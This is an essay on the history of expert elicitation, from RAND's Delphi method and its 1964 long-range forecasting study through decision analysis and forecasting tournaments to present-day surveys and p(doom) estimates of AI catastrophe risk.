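# From RAND's Expert Elicitation Methods to Today's AI Risk Estimates

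## RAND's forecasting problem and today's AI risk estimates

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgements, usually numbers, from people with relevant knowledge. Researchers use it when they need an estimate but have too few past cases to count. One such question is how likely advanced AI systems are to cause human extinction or a disaster close to it, and by when. Published estimates come from surveys, panels, tournaments and individuals.

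In the 1950s and 1960s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, experimented with earlier forms of many of these methods, including anonymous questionnaires, written scenarios and probabilities for events without precedent. They had to make useful judgments about nuclear war and about weapons that had not yet been built.

### What RAND was, and who paid

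RAND (from "research and development") grew out of the Second World War. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after it ended. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes a planning meeting in October 1945 between Arnold, an MIT researcher and three men from the Douglas Aircraft Company. By March 1946, Project RAND was running as a separate division of Douglas under an Army Air Forces contract. According to RAND's *Our History*, its first assignment was to design a satellite in three weeks.

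Douglas worried that the obvious conflict of interest in housing the Air Force's advisers would hurt its chances of selling the Air Force aircraft. In 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit, with a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation. The Air Force still provided most of its money up to 1962, and RAND also did research for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme. Staff liked to call RAND "a university without students", and according to Hounshell, many of them thought their mission was to save the human race.

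The Air Force funded RAND and shaped the questions it studied. Air Force rules required RAND to recommend "preferred" methods of air warfare, and in a talk of about 1955 a RAND speaker explained that "preferred" was meant in the economist's sense of the most capability for a given budget. An air force that has to order bombers now must guess what a war ten years away would look like, even if it doesn't admit it, whereas an academic strategist can decline to guess.

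### Questions without data

RAND's main tool was systems analysis. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history by the professional society for operations research, defines this as comparing alternative courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. The first large example, a study of strategic bombing under Edwin Paxson, included calculations for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. Paxson's team finished it in the days after Washington discovered that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than anyone in the American military had predicted. RAND could do calculations on this scale, but its researchers kept doubting what exactly they should optimise, and whether they could optimise anything under such extreme uncertainty.

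*Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (Dayé, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance in RAND's forecasting problem. The first was technical, as American planners did not know how well the Soviets understood nuclear physics or what they had learned from captured German research. The second was theoretical, as strategists had no theory of what an atomic weapon was for. Bernard Brodie, a Yale professor and one of the leading strategists of the time, reportedly told his wife "Everything that I have written is obsolete" after reading the news of Hiroshima.

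Extending past trends, the usual scientific way to forecast, helped little. Data were rare, and the experts Dayé studied also believed that small, irregular actions could set off sudden leaps, which no trend line would show. RAND's speaker told the Air Force that a specialist's intuition deserves trust within their field, but that these problems were so broad that no one was an expert in the whole. RAND responded by mixing specialists in teams, and later by collecting their judgements through formal procedures.

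Decision-makers asked experts for a way to know the future, and the experts recommended asking experts. Dayé points out that this is somewhat circular, which hardly anyone involved seems to have noticed.

### Whether a judgement can be evidence

Two people at RAND, Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher, did at least try to justify the reply. Both had studied under logical empiricists, philosophers who wanted scientific claims to rest on logic and observation alone. Logical empiricists saw explanation and prediction as the same operation performed at different times. An astronomer explains last year's eclipse by deducing it from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the sun, earth and moon, and predicts next year's by the same kind of deduction.

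Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, accepted that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences, but denied it for the inexact ones. The RAND edition, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960), places engineering and medicine in the inexact group, along with most of the social sciences. In these fields, a good prediction need not wait for a theory that explains it, which leaves room for methods that serve prediction alone. Among these methods, Helmer and Rescher named the systematic use of expert judgement and simulation, including games in which players act out the decisions of governments. Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, describe the same position in Helmer's work more broadly, namely that prediction does not require strict logical derivation and that tacit, personal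 knowledge is crucial to foresight.

For example, an experienced nurse may correctly expect a patient to get worse overnight without being able to state any law that implies it. If the nurse is usually right, the nurse's worry is evidence about the patient, much as a thermometer reading is evidence to someone who doesn't know how thermometers work.

In this example, people trust the thermometer because someone has checked its readings, and they trust the nurse because of the nurse's record on many earlier nights. A specialist on nuclear war has no comparable record. Helmer and Rescher argue that expert judgement is admissible as evidence, but only a record of past forecasts could show whether a particular panel's judgement is any good.

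Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, later gave a more practical defence that is harder to dispute. Public policy already depends on what individuals expect to happen. Even with a formal model, somebody has to choose the assumptions, decide where the model applies and interpret the output. So planners can either wait for an adequate theory of society or collect expert intuitions as systematically as they can. They will rely on intuitions anyway, though this argument doesn't show that the intuitions are right.

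### Knowledge, opinion and speculation

Norman Dalkey, who developed the Delphi questionnaire with Helmer, wanted to describe more precisely what kind of material these intuitions were. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), he complained that analysts usually worked through whatever they had good data for and left the "intangibles" to a final step called interpretation. That step relied on somebody's judgement or wisdom, and he suggested in a footnote that wisdom "is opinion with charisma." Analysts had no standards for telling good judgement or wisdom from bad.

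He sorted the inputs to a decision by the evidence behind them. Knowledge is what people have confirmed thoroughly, such as the fact that unsupported objects fall. Speculation has little or no evidence behind it. He called everything in between opinion, which has some basis but too little to count as knowledge. In 1969, for example, the size of the world's population in 1990 was a matter of opinion. Knowledge is probably true, speculation is probably false, and opinion has a middling chance of being true, so a decision-maker who relies on opinion has to accept a reasonable probability of error.

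Delphi was meant for opinion, the middle ground between knowledge and speculation. Dalkey thought that methods for handling knowledge were in reasonably good order and that speculation was best avoided where possible, and he doubted that refining it would help a decision-maker much. He saw a "conceptual vacuum" in the area of opinion. His earlier paper, *Delphi* (1967), gives a practical sign that a question is a matter of opinion, which is that equally competent people answer it differently. Agreement doesn't show that a question is settled knowledge, because experts can agree without solid evidence.

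Dalkey admitted that the borders between knowledge, opinion and speculation were fuzzy and that he had no objective way to measure the evidence behind a claim. This matters for long-range forecasts, which he placed "at least within the area of opinion, and possibly worse". Estimates of AI catastrophe also range from opinion to speculation. Researchers can observe how present AI systems behave, which gives some forecasts a basis. Claims about systems that nobody has built, several decades out, are probably speculation. A reader can't tell from a figure of 10% alone which kind of estimate it is.

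### The terms

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 expressing how strongly a person believes something, whether or not it has a known frequency. Thousands of past tosses support an estimate of a coin's chance of landing heads, but an analyst who puts the chance of war between two particular countries by 2040 at 0.2 has no such record to use. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, a technical report on subjective probabilities, includes war among its examples of essentially unique events, whose probabilities have to come from personal judgement.

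Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. A forecaster who gives fifty events a 20% chance each is well calibrated at 20% if about ten of them happen. A single event can't show this, because a 20% forecast is consistent with the event either happening or not happening.

RAND summarized a group's answers with the median and the quartile range. Half the answers fall on either side of the median. The quartile range spans the middle half of the answers and measures disagreement. Suppose eight engineers estimate when a new kind of reactor will first supply power, and answer 2030, 2033, 2036, 2038, 2042, 2045, 2060 and 2100. The median is 2040, halfway between the two central answers, and the middle four run from 2036 to 2045. The average is 2048 because the 2100 answer raises it. If that answer had been 2500, the average would be 2098 and the median would still be 2040.

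Delphi builds on those two measures and elicits judgments by questionnaire over several rounds. Dalkey lists its three features as anonymity, controlled feedback between rounds, and a statistical answer for the group. In the reactor example, each engineer would write down a year privately. The organisers would send everyone the median and quartile range, ask those with extreme answers for their reasons, pass the reasons on without names, and invite revisions. After the last round they would report the new median, whether or not the engineers agreed.

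Dalkey's 1967 paper ties each feature of the Delphi method to a fault of committees. Anonymity reduces the influence of the person who talks most, who does not always know the most. Controlled feedback filters out irrelevant talk, and combining the answers statistically reduces the pressure to compromise. People asked experts about the future long before RAND did, but in Dayé's account, RAND added controlled interaction among the experts.

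A scenario is a written account of one way events could unfold, such as a blockade of a city, followed by an airlift to supply it, a plane shot down, and an ultimatum. INFORMS notes that people often call Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst, the father of scenario planning. Scenarios do not strictly need probabilities. RAND researchers would run an analysis across several scenarios and look for a policy that held up in most of them. Planning this way relies much less on anyone's forecast.

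A risk register is a list of risks, usually with ratings of likelihood and severity and a responsible party. A hospital's register might list failure of the backup generator during a power cut, with low likelihood, very high severity, and the head of facilities responsible.

Finally, p(doom) is AI researchers' half-joking name for a person's subjective probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Definitions and time limits vary, so two people can both say 10% when one means extinction by 2100 and the other means a permanent loss of human control at any time. Helmer wrote of many possible futures whose probabilities people can estimate and, to some extent, change. A p(doom) figure therefore includes a guess about what governments and companies will do to prevent the disaster, and people who agree about the technology can disagree about that.

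### AI risk estimates in 2026, and what they assume

People now produce estimates of AI risk in six main ways. Survey teams send the same questionnaire to many AI researchers and publish the spread of their answers. Individuals, often prominent ones, give their own p(doom) figures in interviews or essays. Organisers of forecasting tournaments put dated questions to many participants, including superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments), and score the answers once the outcomes are known. Delphi panels answer questions about AI in anonymous rounds, following RAND's method. Analysts build step-by-step risk models by splitting a disaster into stages, estimating the probability of each stage given the earlier ones, and combining the results. Companies and governments keep risk registers, which list the harms AI systems might cause, along with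 ratings and responsible parties.

These practices share assumptions, though not every practice needs all of them, and doubts about the assumptions are as old as the methods. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The most basic assumption is that subject experts forecast well, but Helmer thought it far from obvious what "expert" should mean. Asking for a probability also means assuming that one number can express a belief, though a hunch and the result of a year's study can both appear as 10%.

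Organisers who return the group's answers between rounds assume that feedback improves estimates, but respondents may just be giving way to the majority. Readers tend to take a narrow spread of answers as a sign of accuracy. Anyone who publishes a single figure combining several people's estimates assumes that it represents the group, though Helmer had already seen a few panels split into two opposing camps. The effort is justified by the assumption that explicit numbers lead to better decisions, yet in 1967 Dalkey knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used Delphi to support a specific policy decision.

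## The 1964 RAND study that forecast thinking machines and major war

In 1963 RAND used its questionnaire method to forecast ten to fifty years ahead. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked panels of experts when dozens of inventions would arrive and how likely another major war was. Decades later, Theodore Gordon, who had been a RAND consultant, described the report as a RAND "best seller" and the first published Delphi study in a handbook chapter also called *The Delphi Method*. Two of the 1964 questions were much like ones people now ask AI researchers, about when machines would outdo nearly all humans at mental work and how likely a worldwide catastrophe was within a stated number of years.

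### Six panels and four questionnaires

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and 7 were RAND consultants, so just over half had ties to the organisation running the study. Engineers and physical scientists were the largest groups, and there were also five writers. The outsiders who agreed to be named included the science fiction authors Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

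The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first round, members of the science panel listed inventions that they thought were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and the organisers trimmed the list to 49. In the second, each member divided 100% probability among a series of time periods for every item. The organisers worked out the year by which each member gave an item an even chance of happening, and took the median of those years as the panel's forecast.

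Ten of the 49 items already showed reasonable agreement. Gordon and Helmer announced these as the consensus and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. From the other 39, they picked 17 that they thought deserved more work and asked for reasons. In the last questionnaire, they set out the majority view and the minority's reasons and asked everyone to estimate again. Because the selection was at their discretion, the final forecasts partly reflect what the two of them found interesting.

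The panels' membership also kept changing between rounds. The 348 completed questionnaires average 14.5 per panel per round, but the attendance figures in the appendix imply that 26 people took part in the automation panel at some point. Eleven of them answered only once, and four answered in all four rounds.

### A machine with an IQ above 150

The automation panel's second questionnaire included an item about computing machines "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The median date was about 2030, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer suspected that the wording caused some of the disagreement, so they replaced the item with a more testable one, about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. Fewer than one person in a thousand scores that high. The new median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025.

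In the final round they explained that a machine would count as comprehending the test if it could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. They also passed on at least one argument for an early date, that researchers would by then have solved problems such as general pattern recognition. The median forecast moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

I doubt many statisticians would agree with Gordon and Helmer that these figures "speak for themselves", because both the question and the respondents changed between rounds. Ten members of the panel answered the second questionnaire, fifteen the third and nineteen the fourth. The drop from 2030 to 1995 mostly reflects a change in the question, since a machine could pass an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth. Only the third and fourth questionnaires asked similar questions, and at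 least four of the people who answered the fourth had not answered the third.

Opinions converged across the study. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the final quartile range was typically about five eighths as wide as the first. The automation panel converged least, to 73% of its original spread, but its range for the IQ machine narrowed from 40 years to 16, or 40% of its original width.

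They also found that panels disagreed more about events further in the future. On average, the quartile range was about as long as the time from 1964 to the median date, and the median fell about a third of the way through the range. An event that the panel expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, would typically have quartiles of 1988 and 2024. By the same rule, the IQ machine, expected 26 years ahead, should have had quartiles of roughly 1981 and 2007. The panel therefore agreed more about this machine than panels usually did about events that far off.

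In several rounds, Gordon and Helmer asked respondents for the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening and the year by which they were 90% confident it would happen. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date, so someone who gave an event even odds within 20 years would want 36 years to be 90% sure. By that ratio, the 90% date for the IQ machine would be about 2011.

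No machine could take such a test in 1990, 2000 or 2011. Chatbots that could handle the verbal questions reached the public in late 2022, and models that could also interpret diagrams followed in 2023. It is debatable when one first deserved a score above 150, partly because developers train models on text that may include the test questions. Any reasonable date falls more than twenty years after the panel's final upper quartile of 2000. The third-round range, which ran to 2025, came much closer to including it, so the extra round made this forecast less accurate while making it look more precise.

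*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) says people should judge forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. The rewording removed some avoidable uncertainty, since panellists no longer had to guess what "most significant" meant. But the narrower range hid the fact that nobody in 1964 knew how hard it would be to build a machine that understood English.

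### The odds of another major war

In June 1963 and again in January 1964, Gordon and Helmer asked members of the war prevention panel for their personal probability of another major war within 10 years and within 25 years. The 10-year median was 10% both times. For the 25-year median, Gordon and Helmer give 25% in their summary and 20% in their closing comments, without explaining the difference. The estimates fell from the first round to the second, so 25% may be the June median and 20% the January one, but this is a guess.

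The ten-year median understated how far estimates fell. Among the people who answered both times, nobody raised their ten-year estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to events in the intervening seven months, which included a treaty banning most nuclear tests. If they were right, the long-range estimates were in large part reactions to recent news.

The panel also estimated how a major war would start if one did:

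| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Escalation of a political crisis | 45% |
| Escalation of violence in a minor war already under way | 37% |
| Inadvertence | 11% |
| Surprise attack with no obvious crisis | 7% |

Multiplying these shares by the ten-year median gives a 4.5% chance of a major war growing out of a political crisis and a less than 1% chance of one starting with a surprise attack.

The panel then proposed 42 measures for preventing war. A build-up of Western conventional forces ranked first, and unilateral American steps toward disarmament ranked last. Each respondent estimated how much the chance of war would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures he favoured. The panel's median estimate fell by 75% for the ten-year period, which would take it from 10% to 2.5%, and by 70% for the 25-year period.

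Gordon and Helmer also calculated how much each individual had cut his own estimate, and the median cut was only 25% for ten years and 33% for 25 years. Both calculations can be correct because, with so few respondents, one person in the middle can move the median a long way. For example, five people might start at 2%, 3%, 10%, 12% and 40%. If the one at 10% cuts his estimate to 2.5% and the other four cut theirs by a quarter, the median estimate falls by 75%, from 10% to 2.5%, though the median individual cut is 25%.

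In their sketch of the world of 1984, Gordon and Helmer put the chance of avoiding a third world war before then at 80 to 85%, and wrote that suitable policies could raise it to 95%. Reaching 95% would take roughly the 75% reduction in the risk of war. With the typical individual's reduction, the chance would rise only to between 85 and 90%.

RAND's question had an event, a deadline, a percentage and a condition, as a carefully worded p(doom) question does. A researcher today might ask for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and then for the chance if governments slow its development. This similarity is not evidence that anyone copied RAND. RAND's panel had fixed deadlines, which many p(doom) figures lack, but the condition in its question was much looser. Each panelist imagined the measures he personally favoured, so one may have pictured more troops and another a stronger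 United Nations. The median combines their answers as if they described the same future.

No such war had come by 1974 or by 1989, but a single outcome says little about whether the panel was well calibrated.

### What Gordon and Helmer thought was wrong

Gordon and Helmer listed many faults in their own procedure. People joined and dropped out between rounds, which Gordon and Helmer thought impeded convergence, and they suggested putting participants under contract. The two-month gaps between rounds probably made the turnover worse. They also regretted having no panel on international relations.

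Gordon and Helmer thought that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. Some, for instance, asked for the date of developments that would happen gradually. Precise wording might have avoided this, but they feared that legalistic questions would repel respondents. Wording could have a large effect on the answers. The science panel's first median date for the widespread use of personality-control drugs was 2050, but two rounds later, after Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item, it was 1983. One respondent complained that people who agreed about all the technology and politics might still give opposite answers because they read the questions differently.

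Members of the weapons panel estimated when each weapon would be ready if current policy continued, and when it would be ready under a crash programme. In the last round they gave a single date that allowed for both possibilities, which should have fallen between the other two. For a few weapons it was later than both. Gordon and Helmer thought it most likely that respondents had assumed in the earlier rounds, without saying so, that somebody had already decided to build the weapon. A forecaster who asks only for a conditional estimate cannot detect such an assumption.

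Not every respondent was competent on every question, and the organisers made this worse by also counting answers from volunteers on other panels. Gordon and Helmer wanted respondents to rate their own competence on each item, but they had no method for comparing one person's self-rating with another's.

Some critics objected to the medians because the person with the far-out opinion may be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that dissenters can give their reasons, so the group rejects an outlying view only when its holder fails to justify it. They admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for those reasons. Their reply also holds only if a dissenter who is right can persuade the others. In 1964, someone who thought the IQ machine would take sixty years would have been right, but could not have proved it to the rest of the panel.

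They responded at greatest length to the objection that a forecast can change what it forecasts. A confident economic prediction may encourage businesses to invest, and a prediction that the Russians will reach the Moon first may make the Americans try harder. Some people therefore argued that stating any probability for such an event was circular.

Gordon and Helmer denied this with a short mathematical argument. Let *e* be the probability of the event if nobody publishes a forecast, and let *f(x)* be its probability if someone announces that the probability is *x*. If announcements have no effect, *f(x)* equals *e* for every *x*. If the forecast tends to fulfil itself, *f(x)* rises as *x* rises, and if it tends to defeat itself, *f(x)* falls. They argued that in each case at least one value *x₀* satisfies *f(x₀)* = *x₀*, so a forecaster who announces *x₀* gives the correct probability even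 after the public has reacted.

For example, suppose the chance of war is 20% if nobody publishes anything, and every 10 points in a published forecast lowers it by 3 points. Announcing 20% would reduce the chance to 14%, so the announcement would be wrong. Announcing 15.4% would reduce it to 15.4%. (They noted afterwards that the social scientist Herbert Simon had published a similar, more detailed argument about election predictions in 1954.)

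This answers the charge of circularity, provided that people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Suppose governments ignore any forecast of war up to 10% and take drastic action above that, so that the true chance is 20% after a low forecast and 2% after a high one. Then no forecast is correct once announced. If forecasts are self-fulfilling, several numbers may be consistent, and the forecaster partly chooses the outcome by choosing which one to announce. In every case the forecaster must also know *f*, which means predicting how the public will react to the prediction.

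Gordon and Helmer emphatically rejected the idea that publishing their results might affect history. Yet in the same report they called a 20% chance of war within 25 years "clearly intolerable" and urged a major effort to reduce it. Three years later, in *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) wrote that the main purpose of long-range forecasts is to alert decision-makers to dangers they must avoid and opportunities they must seize. When such a warning works, the forecast danger becomes less likely.

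### How the forecasts turned out

Gordon later reviewed the 1964 forecasts. He counted organ transplants, oral contraceptives, centralised data banks and automated language translation among the hits, and controlled fusion power, limited weather control, general immunisation and a manned landing on Mars among the "big misses". But he checked only whether each development had happened, while the panels had forecast when, and ignoring the dates made it hard for a forecast to fail.

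The automation panel does much worse when its forecasts are also judged on their dates. The table shows a sample of the forecasts. Gordon and Helmer listed the developments in order of median date but did not write out every date, so some entries are ranges between the nearest dates they did give.

| Forecast | Panel's median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search of legal information | 1974–79 | Right: American lawyers had commercial search services in the 1970s |
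| Office automation displaces a quarter of the work force | 1974–79 | Wrong |
| Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Decades late |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management | 1979 | Too vague to score |
| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | More than 30 years late |
| Universal language evolves from automated communication | 1990–2000 | Has not happened |
| Newspapers printed in the home by remote facsimile | 1990–2010 | Half right: they arrived in time, mostly on screens |
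| International agreements use automation's output to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | Has not happened |

Eight forecasts are too few for a meaningful success rate, but the panel did well on storing and delivering information, while its dates for anything that required a machine to understand language were decades too early. Almost all of its members thought that automation would cause very serious unemployment, and a third expected social upheaval. One respondent wrote that technology and employment were unrelated, and for the 1970s that was closer to the truth than the panel's forecast.

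The vague row is typical of old forecasts. According to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, past forecasters often stated their long-range predictions too imprecisely for anyone to judge them.

Population is easier to score, and the experts did badly. Their median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion, but the world had just over 6 billion people that year. For 2100 they expected about 8 billion. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective for RAND, put the error at about 80 years, because there were already 7.8 billion people in 2020. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that the panel's forecast was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. At 2% a year, roughly the growth rate of the time, the population would have reached about 6.4 billion in 2000, which is closer to the actual figure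 than the panel's median.

Other forecasts from the period were too optimistic. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to the contributors to a separate 1969 Delphi study and found that their predictions had been over-optimistic and that many had become disillusioned with the project. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn, by then no longer at RAND, and Anthony Wiener had listed as very likely by 2000. About 45% came true, though Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of such estimates.

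Helmer grew more confident as he repeated the results. The panels' median dates were the years by which they gave each event a 50% chance, but in his 1967 paper for a conference in Tokyo, Helmer called a permanent colony on the Moon by 2000 "virtually certain". He thought it very probable that by then highly intelligent machines would be working alongside scientists and engineers, and that people could be immune to all bacterial and viral diseases. The science panel's median date for general immunisation was 1994. The study's rule was that the 90% year is 1.8 times as far off as the 50% year, so the panel would not have been 90% sure of it until about 2018.

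## How the methods travelled from RAND to AI research

Today's Delphi panels have a documented descent from RAND. Most other methods of estimating the risk of AI catastrophe do not, although RAND researchers had often tried something similar first. Similarity alone doesn't show that a method came from RAND, because people with the same problem can find the same answer independently. Showing descent takes evidence such as a person who worked in both places, a funder who paid for both, or a citation.

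### Delphi leaves RAND

In 1968 Helmer founded the Institute for the Future with Gordon and Paul Baran, a RAND engineer. According to the SourceWatch wiki article *Institute for the Future*, the Ford Foundation gave the institute a grant and RAND also supported it. Oxenfeldt (1973), in *Futurism*, a review paid for by the Office of Naval Research, wrote that the institute's prospectus described a budget of a million dollars a year and a professional staff that would reach several hundred within a few years.

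Many of the Institute for the Future's customers were companies. The first four reports in its catalogue make up a study of employee benefits for the chemical company DuPont, including one volume for a Delphi study and another for its appendices. Later reports covered the telephone industry for AT&T and losses caused by computer systems for the insurer Skandia. The staff also worked on cross-impact analysis, in which forecasters estimate how much one event would change the probability of others. Gordon and Helmer had developed the idea around a game called Future, which came out in 1966 to celebrate Kaiser Aluminum's twentieth anniversary.

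In *How to Train Your Oracle* (*Social Studies of Science*, 2018), Dayé argues that Delphi's inventors first saw it as a technique, presented it as a scientific method a few years later, and some years after that treated it as a tool. He attributes these changes to the audiences they wanted to reach, operations researchers and public policy specialists. Throughout, the inventors assumed that answers which converge over several rounds amount to a consensus. Dayé thinks this assumption is unjustified for Delphi as a tool, the version most people use.

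The assumption could fail. RAND's first Delphi experiment gave seven specialists one problem, estimating how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. The 1964 panels estimated dates by post for dozens of loosely related inventions. Panellists with that many questions may move toward the median because they have learned something or because they are tired of the questions. Dayé titled his book's chapter on the 1964 study "The Boredom of the Crowd".

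The purpose of forecasting also changed. RAND had started out wanting better estimates for the Air Force. Oxenfeldt found that the most prolific writers on the future had mostly started at RAND, and that government money had created the field. But these writers, like Helmer, mainly wanted to give warnings, and they refused to be judged on accuracy. Oxenfeldt thought the field would be "an abject failure" if judged by its descriptions of the future.

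Governments also adopted Delphi. Cuhls (2023), in *Argumentative Delphi Surveys*, describes how it became an institution in Japan, which repeats its national survey of science and technology every five years. The ninth survey, in 2009, had 2,900 participants, who expected solar power stations in space to be technically feasible in 2027. As the surveys grew, organisers mostly stopped collecting written reasons and gave participants only statistics, because reading thousands of comments between rounds took too long. Newer software lets participants choose from a running list of arguments or add their own. The European Commission used a survey of this kind to help plan its Horizon Europe research programme.

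Medicine now uses Delphi more than any other field. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, counted 19,831 English-language journal articles on Delphi up to May 2022, 65% of them in medical journals. The number of articles rose from 12 in the 1960s to 219 in the 1970s, but only to 252 in the 1980s, the decade after Sackman urged people not to use Delphi until experiments had shown it was sound. It is unclear whether his report caused the slowdown. Doctors and health researchers then adopted the method widely, and the total for the 2010s was 9,892.

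In the 1980s, RAND researchers applied Helmer's argument about inexact sciences to medical procedures that nobody had tested in randomised trials. The result was the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, in which a panel of clinicians rates whether a procedure suits a given kind of patient, meets to discuss the ratings, and rates again. Because the panel meets, the method is less anonymous than Delphi. RAND still maintains Delphi, and published *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* in December 2023.

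Most of these medical panels make decisions that no later event can prove right or wrong, such as which outcomes a clinical trial should record. Thousands of successful medical Delphi studies are therefore weak evidence that a Delphi panel can make accurate forecasts about AI.

### Decision analysis had other parents

Analysts who need the probability of a rare accident often interview experts one at a time and help each one put numbers on their uncertainty. RAND needed such probabilities early on but did not develop this practice, which comes mainly from decision analysis, a way of comparing options by combining subjective probabilities with values for the possible outcomes.

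In an interview with Morris DeGroot published in 1986, the statistician David Blackwell recalled an economist at RAND asking him how to find the probability of a major war in the next five years. The economist was helping to advise the Air Force on its research budget. Blackwell replied that the question made no sense, because probability applied to long runs of repeatable events. The economist said that other statisticians had told him the same. Blackwell was unhappy with his answer, and soon afterwards L. J. Savage, then a statistician at Chicago, convinced him that a personal probability for a single event was meaningful.

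Howard Raiffa, who helped found decision analysis at Harvard, also learned subjective probability outside RAND. In his 2002 memoir, *Decision Analysis*, he says that a 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff converted him and that Savage's book of the same year reassured him. His colleagues at Columbia were so hostile to judgemental probabilities that he became a "closet subjectivist". At Harvard Business School he met Robert Schlaifer, a classical Greek scholar who had taught himself statistics and independently concluded that the standard approach was wrong for business decisions. They and their students collected probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts' quartile ranges were too narrow, containing the true value about a third of the time instead of half.

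Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, where Charles Wolf had invited him to criticise the methods in its reports. He thought the analysts often neglected competing objectives and that "the hard drove out the soft". He wrote a RAND report on decisions with several objectives, which his student Ralph Keeney helped develop into a full theory. This link to RAND is documented, but it concerns how to weigh different goals and has little to do with forecasting.

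Ronald Howard at Stanford chose the name "decision analysis" independently of Raiffa. The practice spread from there through the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation. SRI's Decision Analysis Group had more than 40 people at its height, according to SmartOrg's *What we learned in 50 years*, which is based on an article by Jim Matheson, who led the group. In 1972 Howard, Matheson and Warner North published an analysis of whether the government should seed hurricanes to weaken them, which relied on probabilities for how a seeded storm would behave. In 1975 two members of the SRI group, Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, published their procedure for interviewing experts.

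That procedure became a standard reference for risk analysts. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion described it in their textbook *Uncertainty* (1990), and in 1995 Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 climate scientists to get each one's probability distribution for global warming. American nuclear regulators also used formal expert elicitation in their reactor studies. Acceptance was uneven. Raiffa chaired a National Research Council committee on risk and decision-making, and according to the annotated references in his memoir, its 1982 report on the state of societal risk analysis failed peer review.

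AI analysts who ask specialists for the numbers in step-by-step risk models work in this tradition. The influence of SRI and the nuclear engineers on them is much clearer than any influence from RAND.

### Forecasting tournaments, and a link that runs backwards

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament on world events from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did best. Tetlock had begun collecting and scoring experts' political forecasts in the 1980s, after serving on a National Research Council committee on preventing nuclear war. He later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run tournaments on extinction risks, including those from AI.

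RAND had tried something similar decades earlier. In his handbook chapter, Gordon recalls a little-known project to combine the predictions of horse-racing tipsters. Newspapers printed the tips every day and the results came within 24 hours, so the researchers could check whether a combined forecast beat any single tipster's. The design resembles a forecasting tournament, but Tetlock came to tournaments through psychology and the scoring of weather forecasts.

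Jason Matheny connects RAND and IARPA, but he brought crowd forecasting from IARPA to RAND, not the other way round. He managed the tournament programme at IARPA, became its director in 2015, and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. In 2020 the Georgetown centre opened a public forecasting site called Foretell, which the University of Maryland later took over and renamed INFER. Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022, and INFER moved there afterwards and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND has crowd forecasting today because of IARPA's tournaments, so Matheny's job is not evidence that the tournaments came from RAND.

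RAND and the Forecasting Research Institute also share a funder, Coefficient Giving, which paid for AI work at both. But RAND's best-known recent study of AI catastrophe did not use an expert panel like the one in 1964. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues examined whether an AI system could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, and what abilities it would need. They did not estimate how likely this was.

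### Surveys of AI opinion before 2016

In 1973, Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI research in Edinburgh, reported in *Nature* on a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. He asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence and how great the risk was that they would eventually take over human affairs. Such questions then largely disappeared from published surveys for more than thirty years.

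Also in 1973, Oscar Firschein, Martin Fischler and two colleagues from Lockheed and SRI presented a forecast of AI products at the field's main international conference. They used a version of Delphi, so RAND's method had reached AI research by then. But the surveys that people now cite as forerunners of today's are more like Michie's single questionnaire.

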